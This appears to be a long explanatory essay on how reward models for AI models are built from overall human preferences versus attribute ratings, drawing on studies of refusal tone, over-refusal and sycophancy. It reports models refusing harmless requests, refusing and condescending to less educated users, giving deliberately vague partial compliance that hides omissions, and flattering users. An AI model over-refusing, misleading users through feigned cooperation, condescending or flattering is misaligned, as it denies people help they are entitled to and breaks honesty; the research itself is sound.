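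OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. The new document is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed style guidance and that style should now adapt to what people prefer.

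The new version still names faults in how a model treats people, but in more general terms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model is "risking paternalism or worse" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment for the user's. Paternalism is close to condescension, though a model can act paternalistically while speaking respectfully. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

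Anthropic trains its Claude models on principles that it calls a constitution. According to *SpecEval*, the company describes this as a way to give Claude traits such as "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update probably widened the difference.

The difference matters when turning such a document into a rating form. A rule against unrequested moralizing easily becomes a yes/no question about a reply. Thoughtfulness and over-caution are harder to convert because a rater has to make much of the overall judgment before scoring either one.

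### Who writes the list

Defenders of the overall question can reply that someone still has to decide which attributes go on the form, including preachiness but not curiosity, for example, and how much weight each one gets. Raters who score those attributes are taking measurements for a judgment that the guideline writers have already made. If those writers have odd tastes, or a company's interests in mind, thousands of raters filling in the form faithfully will not correct for that.

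OpenAI's rewrite shows how quickly a list can change. Mowshowitz points out that the old version had whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that OpenAI removed much of this as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake because these qualities are more than style. A developer whose rating form followed the document would have dropped its curiosity row at the end of October, even if raters still valued curiosity as much as before.

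The image experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen list of attributes can make a reward model less accurate. The experiments used about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for satisfaction. One kind of reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Another first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was photorealistic or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them with a weighted sum. The direct model predicted the ratings of new images better.

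This may have happened because the attribute labels came from AI models rather than people. The weighted sum may also have been too simple, or the twelve attributes may have been the wrong ones. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which a decision tree defined an image as good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on labels for exactly those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding more attributes made little difference, but performance dropped dramatically when the list included none of the three.

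Attribute labels can therefore help developers who already know what people care about. The researchers knew this because they had built the standard themselves. Nobody has that advantage with real users, so the second experiment supports the holist's worry at least as much as it supports attribute ratings.

The best answer to the holist is that overall preferences don't leave the judgment to the raters either. Somebody chooses the requests, the raters, the instructions and the model that writes the replies, and these choices can matter as much as a list of attributes does. Suppose the raters and weights in the invented example stay the same, but the more accurate reply is the preachier one in only 20 of the 100 pairs. The preachier reply then wins about 18 pairs instead of 59, so the raters appear to dislike preachiness rather than favor it, even though only the model's replies have changed.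 This effect would be hard to object to, because nobody intended it or wrote it down.

People can argue with a written list. Mowshowitz could compare the old and new texts and complain about the missing sections, whereas a change in the pool of raters would have given outsiders nothing to compare. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as part of the reason for having the document, since the company wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. In early 2025, OpenAI announced that it was putting the Model Spec in the public domain and releasing the prompts it used to test models against it. About 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules in pilot studies, and OpenAI made some changes as a result.

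This openness is limited. OpenAI still decides which suggestions to accept, and it noted in the 2025 version that the public text "may not include every detail". A published list of faults also doesn't show how much weight each one gets. A developer could keep its rating form and formula private while pointing to a public document that only loosely resembles them. Outsiders would then be little better off than with overall preferences.

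Developers can also leave the weights to the raters. If raters give an overall preference as well as attribute scores, a regression can estimate the weights from their choices, as in the example, and the guideline writers decide only which attributes to list. The choices also provide some check on the list. In the mortgage example, the overall values revealed that the list was missing a row for condescension.

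## Can attribute scores be recombined into the overall preference?

If a weighted sum of attribute scores could reproduce raters' overall choices, a developer would lose little by asking only about attributes. Researchers test this by scoring replies on each attribute, finding the weights that best predict which reply raters chose, and checking the predictions. The weighted sums predict the choices fairly well, but it is hard to tell what their errors mean.

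### Thirty-two features and a sum

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for attributes in seven existing datasets of overall preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers such as math and coding. They neither asked raters for attribute scores nor wrote a list of attributes beforehand. Instead, software found the attributes in four steps:

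1. An embedding model turns each reply into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract the numbers for reply B from those for reply A.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Because so few can be active, each feature tends to stand for one recurring difference, such as one reply having more emojis.
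3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the replies apart. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't track the feature.
4. A logistic regression predicts raters' choices from a weighted sum of the features.

They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives A better odds in a randomly chosen pair where the rater chose A than in one where the rater chose B. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

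For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, which reads the full text but gives no reasons for its scores. Across five of the datasets, the sum had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the sum achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, but this share varied a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | AUC, sum of features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain |
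|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On LMArena, a site where users vote between replies from two anonymous models, a short list of attributes predicts votes about as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, such a list does little better than guessing. Even the reward model predicted only 68.6% of choices correctly on Community Alignment.

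The features seem to match things that raters notice. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

However, the features are computed from an embedding rather than scored by raters. A rater might notice condescension that the embedding doesn't capture, or might let a general impression of the reply affect every score. The study therefore shows how well a short list of attributes can predict choices, but not how well raters' own attribute scores would predict them.

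### Raters punish refusals in one dataset and reward them in another

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A dataset can measure a preference about some quality only if the two replies in a pair regularly differ in it. Raters express a preference when that difference predicts their choices. If both replies in every pair preach equally, the choices can't show what raters think of preaching.

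What a dataset can measure depends largely on how the developer generates the replies. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM took its replies from 21 different models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment had a single model write four replies expressing diverse values, which differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer would probably learn more about preachiness from PRISM's method.

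Refusals show how much expressed preferences can vary. On LMArena, refusing lowers a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points after controlling for length, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the researchers found replies that correctly refused toxic requests, often paired with replies that gave unsafe content. Avoiding sexual descriptions lowers the win rate by 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

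HH-RLHF raters have the opposite preference, at least for dangerous requests. Replies lose 14 points when they engage with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. But they also lose 14 points when they express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly. A single weight for "declines to answer" would have to cover both cases.

A developer who pooled LMArena and HH-RLHF would get a weight for refusal that fits neither dataset. The weight has opposite signs in the two, and it isn't clear why, because they also differ in raters, requests and instructions.

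To correct the LMArena data, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores barely changed. So overall labels can contain enough information to find and remove a fault, even if nobody rated that attribute. But the researchers had to overrule the raters to do this, because a sum of attribute scores that reproduced the votes would have kept the penalty for refusing.

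PRISM raters dislike both replies that assert definite opinions on controversial topics (−8 points) and replies that won't express any (−14 points). They seem to want something in between, which a single linear weight on "opinionated" can't represent. The weighted sum can capture this preference only because the autoencoder found a separate feature for each extreme.

In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters identify as center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs of replies and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. The weight for this attribute therefore probably depends on context, and −34 would be wrong for a user who asked how to cut their carbon emissions.

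### What makes up the gap

Attributes left off the list, interactions between attributes, and weights that change with context could all contribute to the missing third of the reward model's gain, so that third may not be quality that only a judgment of the whole reply can capture.

A linear model that used all 1,536 embedding differences achieved 77% of the reward model's gain. So about 10 of the missing 33 percentage points come from reducing those differences to 32 features, and most likely reflect missing attributes. The other 23 or so are the gap between that linear model and the reward model, which takes the text itself as input. The reward model may use details that the embeddings leave out, which would again be missing attributes. It can also let the value of warmth depend on how simple the reply is, or the value of a warning depend on the request. The study can't distinguish between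 these explanations.

Embedding each prompt together with its reply barely changed the linear model's average AUC, which went from 0.703 to 0.704. Movva and colleagues suggest that replies often reveal the prompt anyway, as when one begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". This is only weak evidence against large context effects. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so most of what the prompt adds cancels out in the subtraction. A linear model also gives each remaining number a fixed weight, so it can't learn that a warning matters more when the request involves bleach, unless the embedding has already combined the two.

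Disagreement between raters probably explains little of this gap, because neither model's input identifies the rater, so disagreement limits both models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which all seven people agreed that one reply was more qualified and the other more direct, but five preferred the direct reply and two the qualified one. No formula based only on those two attributes could predict all seven choices.

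Some evidence suggests that attribute lists can omit features related to people's ratings. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 participants said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated replies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed these data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found that features not covered by the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities.

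The text measures may have been poor, so a developer shouldn't conclude that the seven qualities were the wrong ones. Participants who prioritized a quality favored models that other participants had perceived as strong in it, but not replies that scored higher on the text measure. Length may predict ratings partly because people take a longer reply to be more informative, in which case length is a sign of a quality already on the list.

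Researchers can test whether two attributes interact by adding their product to the sum and checking whether it matters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tried this with length and citation diversity, using two datasets of answers to research questions. The product was significant in one of ten models, which described an LLM judge, and in neither of the two models of human preferences. This counts slightly against the holist, but length and citation diversity have little to do with tone. Warmth and simplification seem more likely to clash. Testing every pair is also a lot of work, since 32 features make 496 pairs.

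A sum of attribute scores can predict almost every choice and still miss a serious interaction between attributes. In the mortgage example, raters like warm replies and simplified replies but find a reply condescending when it is both. If a warm, simplified reply appears in 4 of every 100 pairs, a sum that gives one point for each attribute gets those 4 pairs wrong and ranks the other 96 correctly. A developer might see 96% accuracy and train an assistant on the sum, which gives its highest score to the condescending reply.

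*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming preferences are linear can significantly affect item rankings and comparisons of how much different criteria matter.

### Letting the weights vary

There is better evidence that the weights depend on context than that the attributes interact. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,200 pairs of replies from the site now called LMArena. GPT-4-Turbo rated the replies on 29 properties, such as friendliness, politeness and supporting the user's views. The researchers recorded which reply did better on each property, then fitted a separate weighted sum for each type of request.

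A single weight for warmth would be wrong for many requests, because how much people value warmth depends on the kind of request. Friendliness was among the three properties people liked most in casual chat and discussions of values, but among the three they liked least in language tasks such as translation and summarizing. When users expressed feelings, empathy mattered most to them.

The fitted sums matched 78% of human choices. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers appear to have checked the sums on the same pairs they used to fit them. They sometimes fitted 29 weights to only about 400 pairs, and they left out ties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each attribute acts independently and may miss complex interactions.

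Weights also vary between users. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes from the same site and checked its predictions on another 12,921. The statistical model values each reply by its judged accuracy, thirteen features such as length and tables, and the language model that wrote it, with weights that change with the prompt and the user. They then used it to compare picking each reply from ten language models with always using the best single one. It predicts that users would prefer the picked reply 54% of the time if it was chosen to suit the prompt, and 65% if it was chosen to suit both the prompt and the user. Nobody has tested these predictions on live users.

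Learning one person's weights takes a lot of data. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, 40 votes per user captured 58% of the additional benefit from knowing the user. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of these participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better model for everyone.

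#### How ArmoRM sets its weights

The nineteen-attribute reward model from Wang and colleagues, called ArmoRM, adjusts its weights to the prompt but not to the user. It scores a reply as follows:

1. An 8-billion-parameter language model, which had already learned from pairwise preferences, converts the prompt and reply into a list of numbers.
2. A linear layer turns those numbers into nineteen predicted ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learned to do this from absolute ratings in eight datasets.
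3. Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. Wang and colleagues chose the multiples so that, on a reference dataset, the corrected ratings had no correlation with verbosity.
4. A gating network reads only the prompt and outputs nineteen weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.
5. ArmoRM multiplies each corrected rating by its weight and adds up the results.

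In symbols, with x for the prompt, y for the reply, g for the weights and r′ for the corrected ratings:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y)$$

A made-up example shows how the gating network can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a reply with a safety warning gets 5 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and the same reply without the warning gets 2 and 4. For a question about mixing cleaning products, the network might assign a weight of 0.7 to safety and 0.3 to helpfulness, so the reply with the warning wins by 4.4 to 2.6. For a question about a frozen program, the weights might be 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, so the reply without the warning wins by 3.8 to 3.2.

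Because the weights can't be negative, the network can reduce the weight on safety to almost zero but can't make a high safety rating lower a reply's score. The reply with the needless warning loses here only because raters also found it less helpful. If they had given both versions a 4 for helpfulness, the one with the warning would still win. ArmoRM therefore penalizes over-caution only if one of its other ratings reflects it.

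On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Attribute ratings may not have caused the improvement, because ArmoRM started from a model trained on pairwise preferences and was then trained on many more datasets.

#### Attributes without attribute labels

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to extract several attributes from overall preferences alone. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtracted the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen reply's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a small reward model. To fit a new user, the method measures how well each direction predicts a small sample of that user's choices and gives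 more weight to those that predict better.

Some directions matched recognizable qualities. When the embeddings came from the smaller of two reward models, a reward model with a single output picked the more user-friendly reply 51% of the time, and the best direction picked it 80% of the time. For humor, the figures were 69% and 96%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 directions using the same examples on which they report accuracy, and a category could have fewer than 100 examples. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 73.3% to 73.5%.

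The directions reflect what raters want less than the method's name suggests. The analysis multiplies each difference by itself, so in the researchers' formula, swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a pair would leave the directions unchanged. The directions therefore describe how replies differ, which Movva and colleagues would call measurable preferences. The choices affect the result later, when the user's sample is used to set the weights. Any weighted sum of directions is another direction, so the method can't represent an interaction between attributes unless the embeddings already contain it.

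### A new list for every request

A rubric written for a single request can change the attributes as well as their weights. For the bleach question, it could require a warning about toxic gas; for the frozen program, it could penalize any warning about self-harm. This would solve much of the context problem, but it would take good rubrics for millions of requests, so in practice a language model would have to write them.

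Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether models can do this. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies with human preference labels and deliberately chose hard ones. In many, the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes/no questions for each request without seeing the replies. The researchers then asked LLM judges to choose the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, or with the human one. These are the results for four of the seven judges they compared, as percentages of choices that matched the human label:

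| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would get 50%, so the judges' own rubrics were of little use on these pairs. The human rubrics recovered most of the preferences, even though they were short and the experts who wrote them knew nothing about the replies. This is good evidence for using attributes. With only two randomly chosen items from the human rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75%. ArmoRM, which uses a fixed list of nineteen attributes, scored 50.3%.

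The models failed mostly because they chose the wrong criteria. Depending on the method, their rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. For example, one user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the assistant to notice the missing interest rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favored a reply that assumed a rate of 3%.

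Even with human rubrics, the judges sometimes combined their answers to the criteria badly. One judge recognized that a reply lacked the complete replacement code that was essential, but chose it for its better explanation. Another picked the reply that met four of five criteria, although both replies failed a requirement the rubric treated as essential. A weighted sum could enforce such a requirement by giving it more weight than all the others combined, but the rubrics had no weights. In a third case, both replies met every criterion, so the judge had to invent a new one to choose between them.

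Methods for writing rubrics have improved since then, though not by much on these pairs. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per request and kept the one that best separated a strong model's replies from a weak model's. The system then looked for missing criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad replies and checking whether the rubric caught them, and removed criteria that seemed misleading. Its rubrics agreed with 59.8% of the human preferences in RubricBench, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. The next best method, a coding agent with no set procedure for writing rubrics, reached 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

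These figures would be higher on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better rubrics than GPT-5.1. But the way Rubricon removes criteria is a particular problem for interaction quality. It drops any criterion that the weak model's replies satisfy more often than the strong model's by over 10 percentage points. If the strong model avoided moralizing in 60% of its replies and the weak model avoided it in 80%, Rubricon would delete "does not moralize" as misleading, and the rubric would no longer penalize moralizing. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the rubrics, and those experts would probably catch this if they cared about tone.

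### Collecting both and learning the combination

A middle position is to collect both attribute scores and overall preferences, then learn from the data how the attributes combine. ArmoRM does this, as do Nvidia's combined HelpSteer2 model and "compositional preference models", in which a language model scores the attributes. *OpenRubrics* (2025) takes a similar approach with written criteria. It has a language model compare chosen and rejected replies to infer criteria that might explain the choice, then keeps only the rubrics that lead to the same preference as the rater's.

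The main advantage is that the overall label can reveal mistakes in the list of attributes, as it did in the mortgage example. If the sum of attribute scores keeps mispredicting preferences for warm, simplified replies, the developer can add the product of warmth and simplification, or a new row for condescension, and check whether predictions improve on pairs not used for fitting. That would test the independence condition from decision theory instead of assuming it.

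The developer doesn't need both labels for every reply. ArmoRM learned its attribute ratings and their weights from separate datasets, so most raters could give a quick overall preference while a smaller group filled in the longer attribute form. A subset with both labels would still help, because differences between the two groups of raters couldn't explain a wrong prediction there.

Having several raters judge the same pairs would also help. If raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect formula could predict only 60% of individual choices, and a developer who didn't know about the split might waste time looking for a missing attribute. Movva and colleagues used a reward model to estimate how much was predictable, but that only shows how much one kind of model could predict. Repeated ratings would give a more direct estimate of the limit.

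Learning a combination of attribute scores is useful mainly because the developer can inspect it and change parts of it. After finding that LMArena voters penalize correct refusals, for example, a developer could remove that penalty and keep the voters' preference for direct answers. If the only aim is to predict votes, the developer might as well train on the raters' overall choices, since a learned combination only approximates them. On RubricBench, two ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models scored about 47%, so ArmoRM's more elaborate design made little difference on hard pairs.

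The developer can't tell from the learned weights when to make such a change. In the LMArena votes, people preferred an assistant that complies with toxic requests. A formula that reproduced this preference perfectly would model the voters accurately but would be a bad guide for training an assistant.

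## Do preachiness, condescension and over-caution show in preferences and harm labels?

If overall preferences favor replies that comply with toxic requests, a developer can add harm labels to catch those replies. But harm labels contain almost no information about how a reply treats the user. Overall preferences can contain more, depending on what raters like and whether the replies they compare differ in tone.

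### A refusal passes as safe whatever its tone

A rater checking replies against a list of harm categories would pass both of OpenAI's refusals to tell racist jokes, the brief one and the one that adds a reminder about kindness, because neither is racist.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how much refusals vary in ways that such a check ignores. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models from six model families. The requests, 132 from a safety benchmark and 68 from real chat logs, covered the 14 harm categories of a widely used safety classifier, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. The researchers labeled the 3,200 replies in three layers:

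| Layer | What the label records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the model did what the user asked | 77% refused, 17% complied fully, 4% complied partly |
| Rationale | The reason that a refusal gives | 70% ethical grounds, 23% no reason, 6% the developer's policy, 1% inability |
| Wording | Whether the refusal is explicit, and whether it includes features such as an apology, empathy, moral disapproval or an alternative | 90% explicit, 55% offered to help with something else, 39% gave a safer substitute |

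Safety filters blocked most of the remaining replies. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand. They agreed on every action and rationale, and nearly always on wording. GPT-5.5 then labeled the full set.

Models that look equally safe refused in very different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

The 70% figure doesn't measure preachiness, because a refusal counts as ethical if it says in half a sentence that the request could get someone hurt, and most users wouldn't call that a lecture. The label for moral disapproval comes closer to measuring preachiness, because it applies only when the reply presents the user's request or intent as wrong. It appeared in about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm, less than in any other group of harm categories. Li and colleagues find even this rate worrying,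 since people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance calls for a nonjudgmental attitude.

A developer who knew only that the model refused a request about self-harm would have little idea whether the reply contained disapproval, because a 40–60 split leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty out of a maximum of 1.

Harm labels would also have missed a large change in how models refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. No other wording consistently made up for the missing apologies. Users may not have lost much, though, since some probably found a stock apology as irritating as a lecture.

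The study can't settle this because the researchers didn't ask users how the refusals felt. They use linguistic theories of "face", the self-image people want others to respect, to predict that disapproval will shame or provoke users. That seems likely for someone in distress. It is less clear that a model should avoid disapproval when someone asks for help with a violent crime, and the researchers chose requests for the study because they were harmful.

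The labels closest to lecturing were among the least reliable. One marks replies that present an alternative as morally better than what the user asked for. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, and it identified only 6 of the 20 replies that people had given this label.

### When empathy implies that the user is ill

The empathy label supports the holist's claim that the value of a sentence depends on the rest of the exchange. It covers replies that express concern for the user's feelings or welfare, or that treat the user as vulnerable and suggest support. Both are presumably good when the user has mentioned self-harm.

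Refusals on sex-related crimes had this label 23% of the time, compared with 8% for hate. Li and colleagues read the replies about sexual and violent crimes and found that some of the "empathy" implied that the user had a mental illness. For example, when one user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. The researchers argue that this judges the user about as harshly as open disapproval would.

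GPT-5.5 and the human labelers agreed almost perfectly on which replies contained empathy (kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), so careless labeling doesn't explain the problem. But labelers can agree that a reply contains empathy without establishing that the empathy improves it. A developer who gave empathy a fixed positive weight would reward a model for diagnosing its users.

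People who favor attribute scores could split the label into one row for concern that fits what the user said and another for implying that the user is ill. That would probably work, as adding a row for condescension did in the mortgage example. But the researchers saw that a second row was needed only by reading the replies alongside the requests. A rater scoring the new row would also have to judge whether the user's words justified the concern, because some people who ask how to hurt someone really are struggling with violent urges and might welcome the suggestion.

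### Faults in replies to harmless questions

Over-caution is even harder to find with harm labels, because an assistant that refused everything would have none of its replies labeled harmful. For example, if a user asks how to pick the lock on their own shed and the assistant refuses, neither the request nor the reply is harmful.

Over-refusal tests deal with this by counting refusals of requests known to be harmless. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia on 421 social issues. They chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably a reaction to the topic. In summer 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

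The researchers run the test repeatedly and have found changes that the developers did not announce. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. An average over all topics would have hidden both changes.

A test like this detects only refusals, which are one kind of over-caution. A model that repeated the passage but added needless warnings would presumably count as having complied. Asking a model to copy out encyclopedia text is also unusual, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused.

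Condescension can also appear in replies to harmless questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question, they added a short user biography, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They then read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated ones.

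Some of these replies imitated broken English, which a harm check might flag as hateful. Others were polite, including one in which the model declined to answer because the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Claude refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no user biography, even though it answered many of the same questions correctly for other users. A rater who saw only the polite refusal might think the model was sensibly declining a question it couldn't answer. To recognize the condescension, the rater would need to see the reply a professor got to the same question, and neither overall preferences nor attribute scores normally include that comparison.

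This is one of the few direct counts of condescension, but the models date from early 2024. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies, mostly written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. The study also didn't collect preferences, so we can't tell whether raters would have marked these replies down.

### Three things a preference can do with a fault

Unlike harm labels, overall preferences can respond to tone. In the Bradley-Terry formula, we can separate a fault such as preachiness from everything else that affects the choice. Let *d* be how much more of the fault reply A has than reply B, and let *w* be the weight that raters give it:

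$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = (\text{everything else}) + w \times d$$

There are three cases:

- **The preference registers the fault.** Raters dislike it, so *w* is negative, and a reply with more of the fault wins less often than it otherwise would.
- **The preference rewards the fault.** Raters like it, so *w* is positive.
- **The data never vary on the fault.** Here *d* is always 0, so the preference isn't measurable in Movva and colleagues' sense.

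More preference data will help reduce a fault such as preachiness only if raters dislike it. Even then, raters can prefer the preachier reply in most pairs because it is more accurate. If they like the fault, more data will train the model to commit it more reliably.

Different users can also fall under different cases. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analyzed more than 7,500 conversations in which people rated the replies. Users who wrote more toxic prompts also rated toxic replies higher. Compared with other users, those who thought AI should reflect their own values rated curious replies higher and replies with reasoning and nuance lower. A single average weight would hide such differences, and could be near zero even if every user had a strong opinion.

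### Raters notice tone when the verdict stays the same

The cleanest evidence that preferences reflect tone comes from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, a preregistered experiment with 200 people. The researchers took replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The replies, some written by people and some by models, all said yes. Language models then rewrote them to be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's view and softening claims, though a receptive reply can still disagree. The rewrites still said that the poster was in the wrong.

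Participants saw each original next to its rewrite and rated both from 1 to 7 for quality. Rewrites of replies by people scored 1.50 points higher than the originals. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and would rather take their own problems to its author. The results were similar among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain them. The rewriting may also have made the replies more fluent, which might explain some of the improvement.

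For replies by models, the rewrites scored only 0.13 points higher. Rewriting made these replies a lot more receptive, but they were already fairly receptive. Quality rose by about 0.56 points per standard deviation of added receptiveness for the human replies and 0.06 for the model replies. So the benefit of a kinder tone seems to shrink quickly once a reply is reasonably polite, although the two groups of replies probably differed in other ways too. A reward model that learned the value of tone from blunt human comments would overestimate that value for a modern assistant.

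Dismissiveness and condescension are related but distinct, since a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings at length and still talk down to them.

### Raters dislike refusals, including the right ones

Studies of refusals are less clean, because the replies differ in what they provide as well as in how they say it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people eight requests each, along with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to find material that could be turned against a group of people. They then read one of five kinds of reply and rated it on 7-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration:

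| Kind of reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the request |

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusal least. Partial compliance lowered their ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did, and explained refusals and redirections fell in between. This fits an earlier study by Wester and colleagues (2024), summarized by Li and colleagues, in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that informed or redirected them.

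These ratings reflect over-caution but don't distinguish it from warranted caution, because participants marked down justified refusals as well as refusals of harmless requests. They preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, and the motive had a negligible effect on ratings overall. The LMArena votes against correct refusals follow the same pattern. Training on such ratings would reduce warranted caution along with over-caution, so a developer would need a separate label for whether the request called for a refusal.

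Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Users may rate it well partly because they don't realize the assistant is holding something back. After a plain refusal, a user with a legitimate need at least knows to look elsewhere. If that matters, the ratings reward a fault, and users who haven't noticed the omission can't account for it in an overall score.

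Reward models rated refusals differently from the participants. The researchers tested six, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, and partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked way of refusing. Several gave direct refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. This may be because their training data favored clear refusals of unsafe requests. A developer shouldn't assume that a reward model trained on preferences will reproduce what users say about tone.

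The study doesn't isolate preachiness either, because it compares giving a reason with giving none, not a short, neutral reason with a moral one. Explained refusals beat direct ones on average, but that could happen even if users hate lectures, as long as most of the explanations were brief.

### Raters reward flattery

The best evidence that overall ratings can reward a fault comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own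 lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set to be either sycophantic or not.

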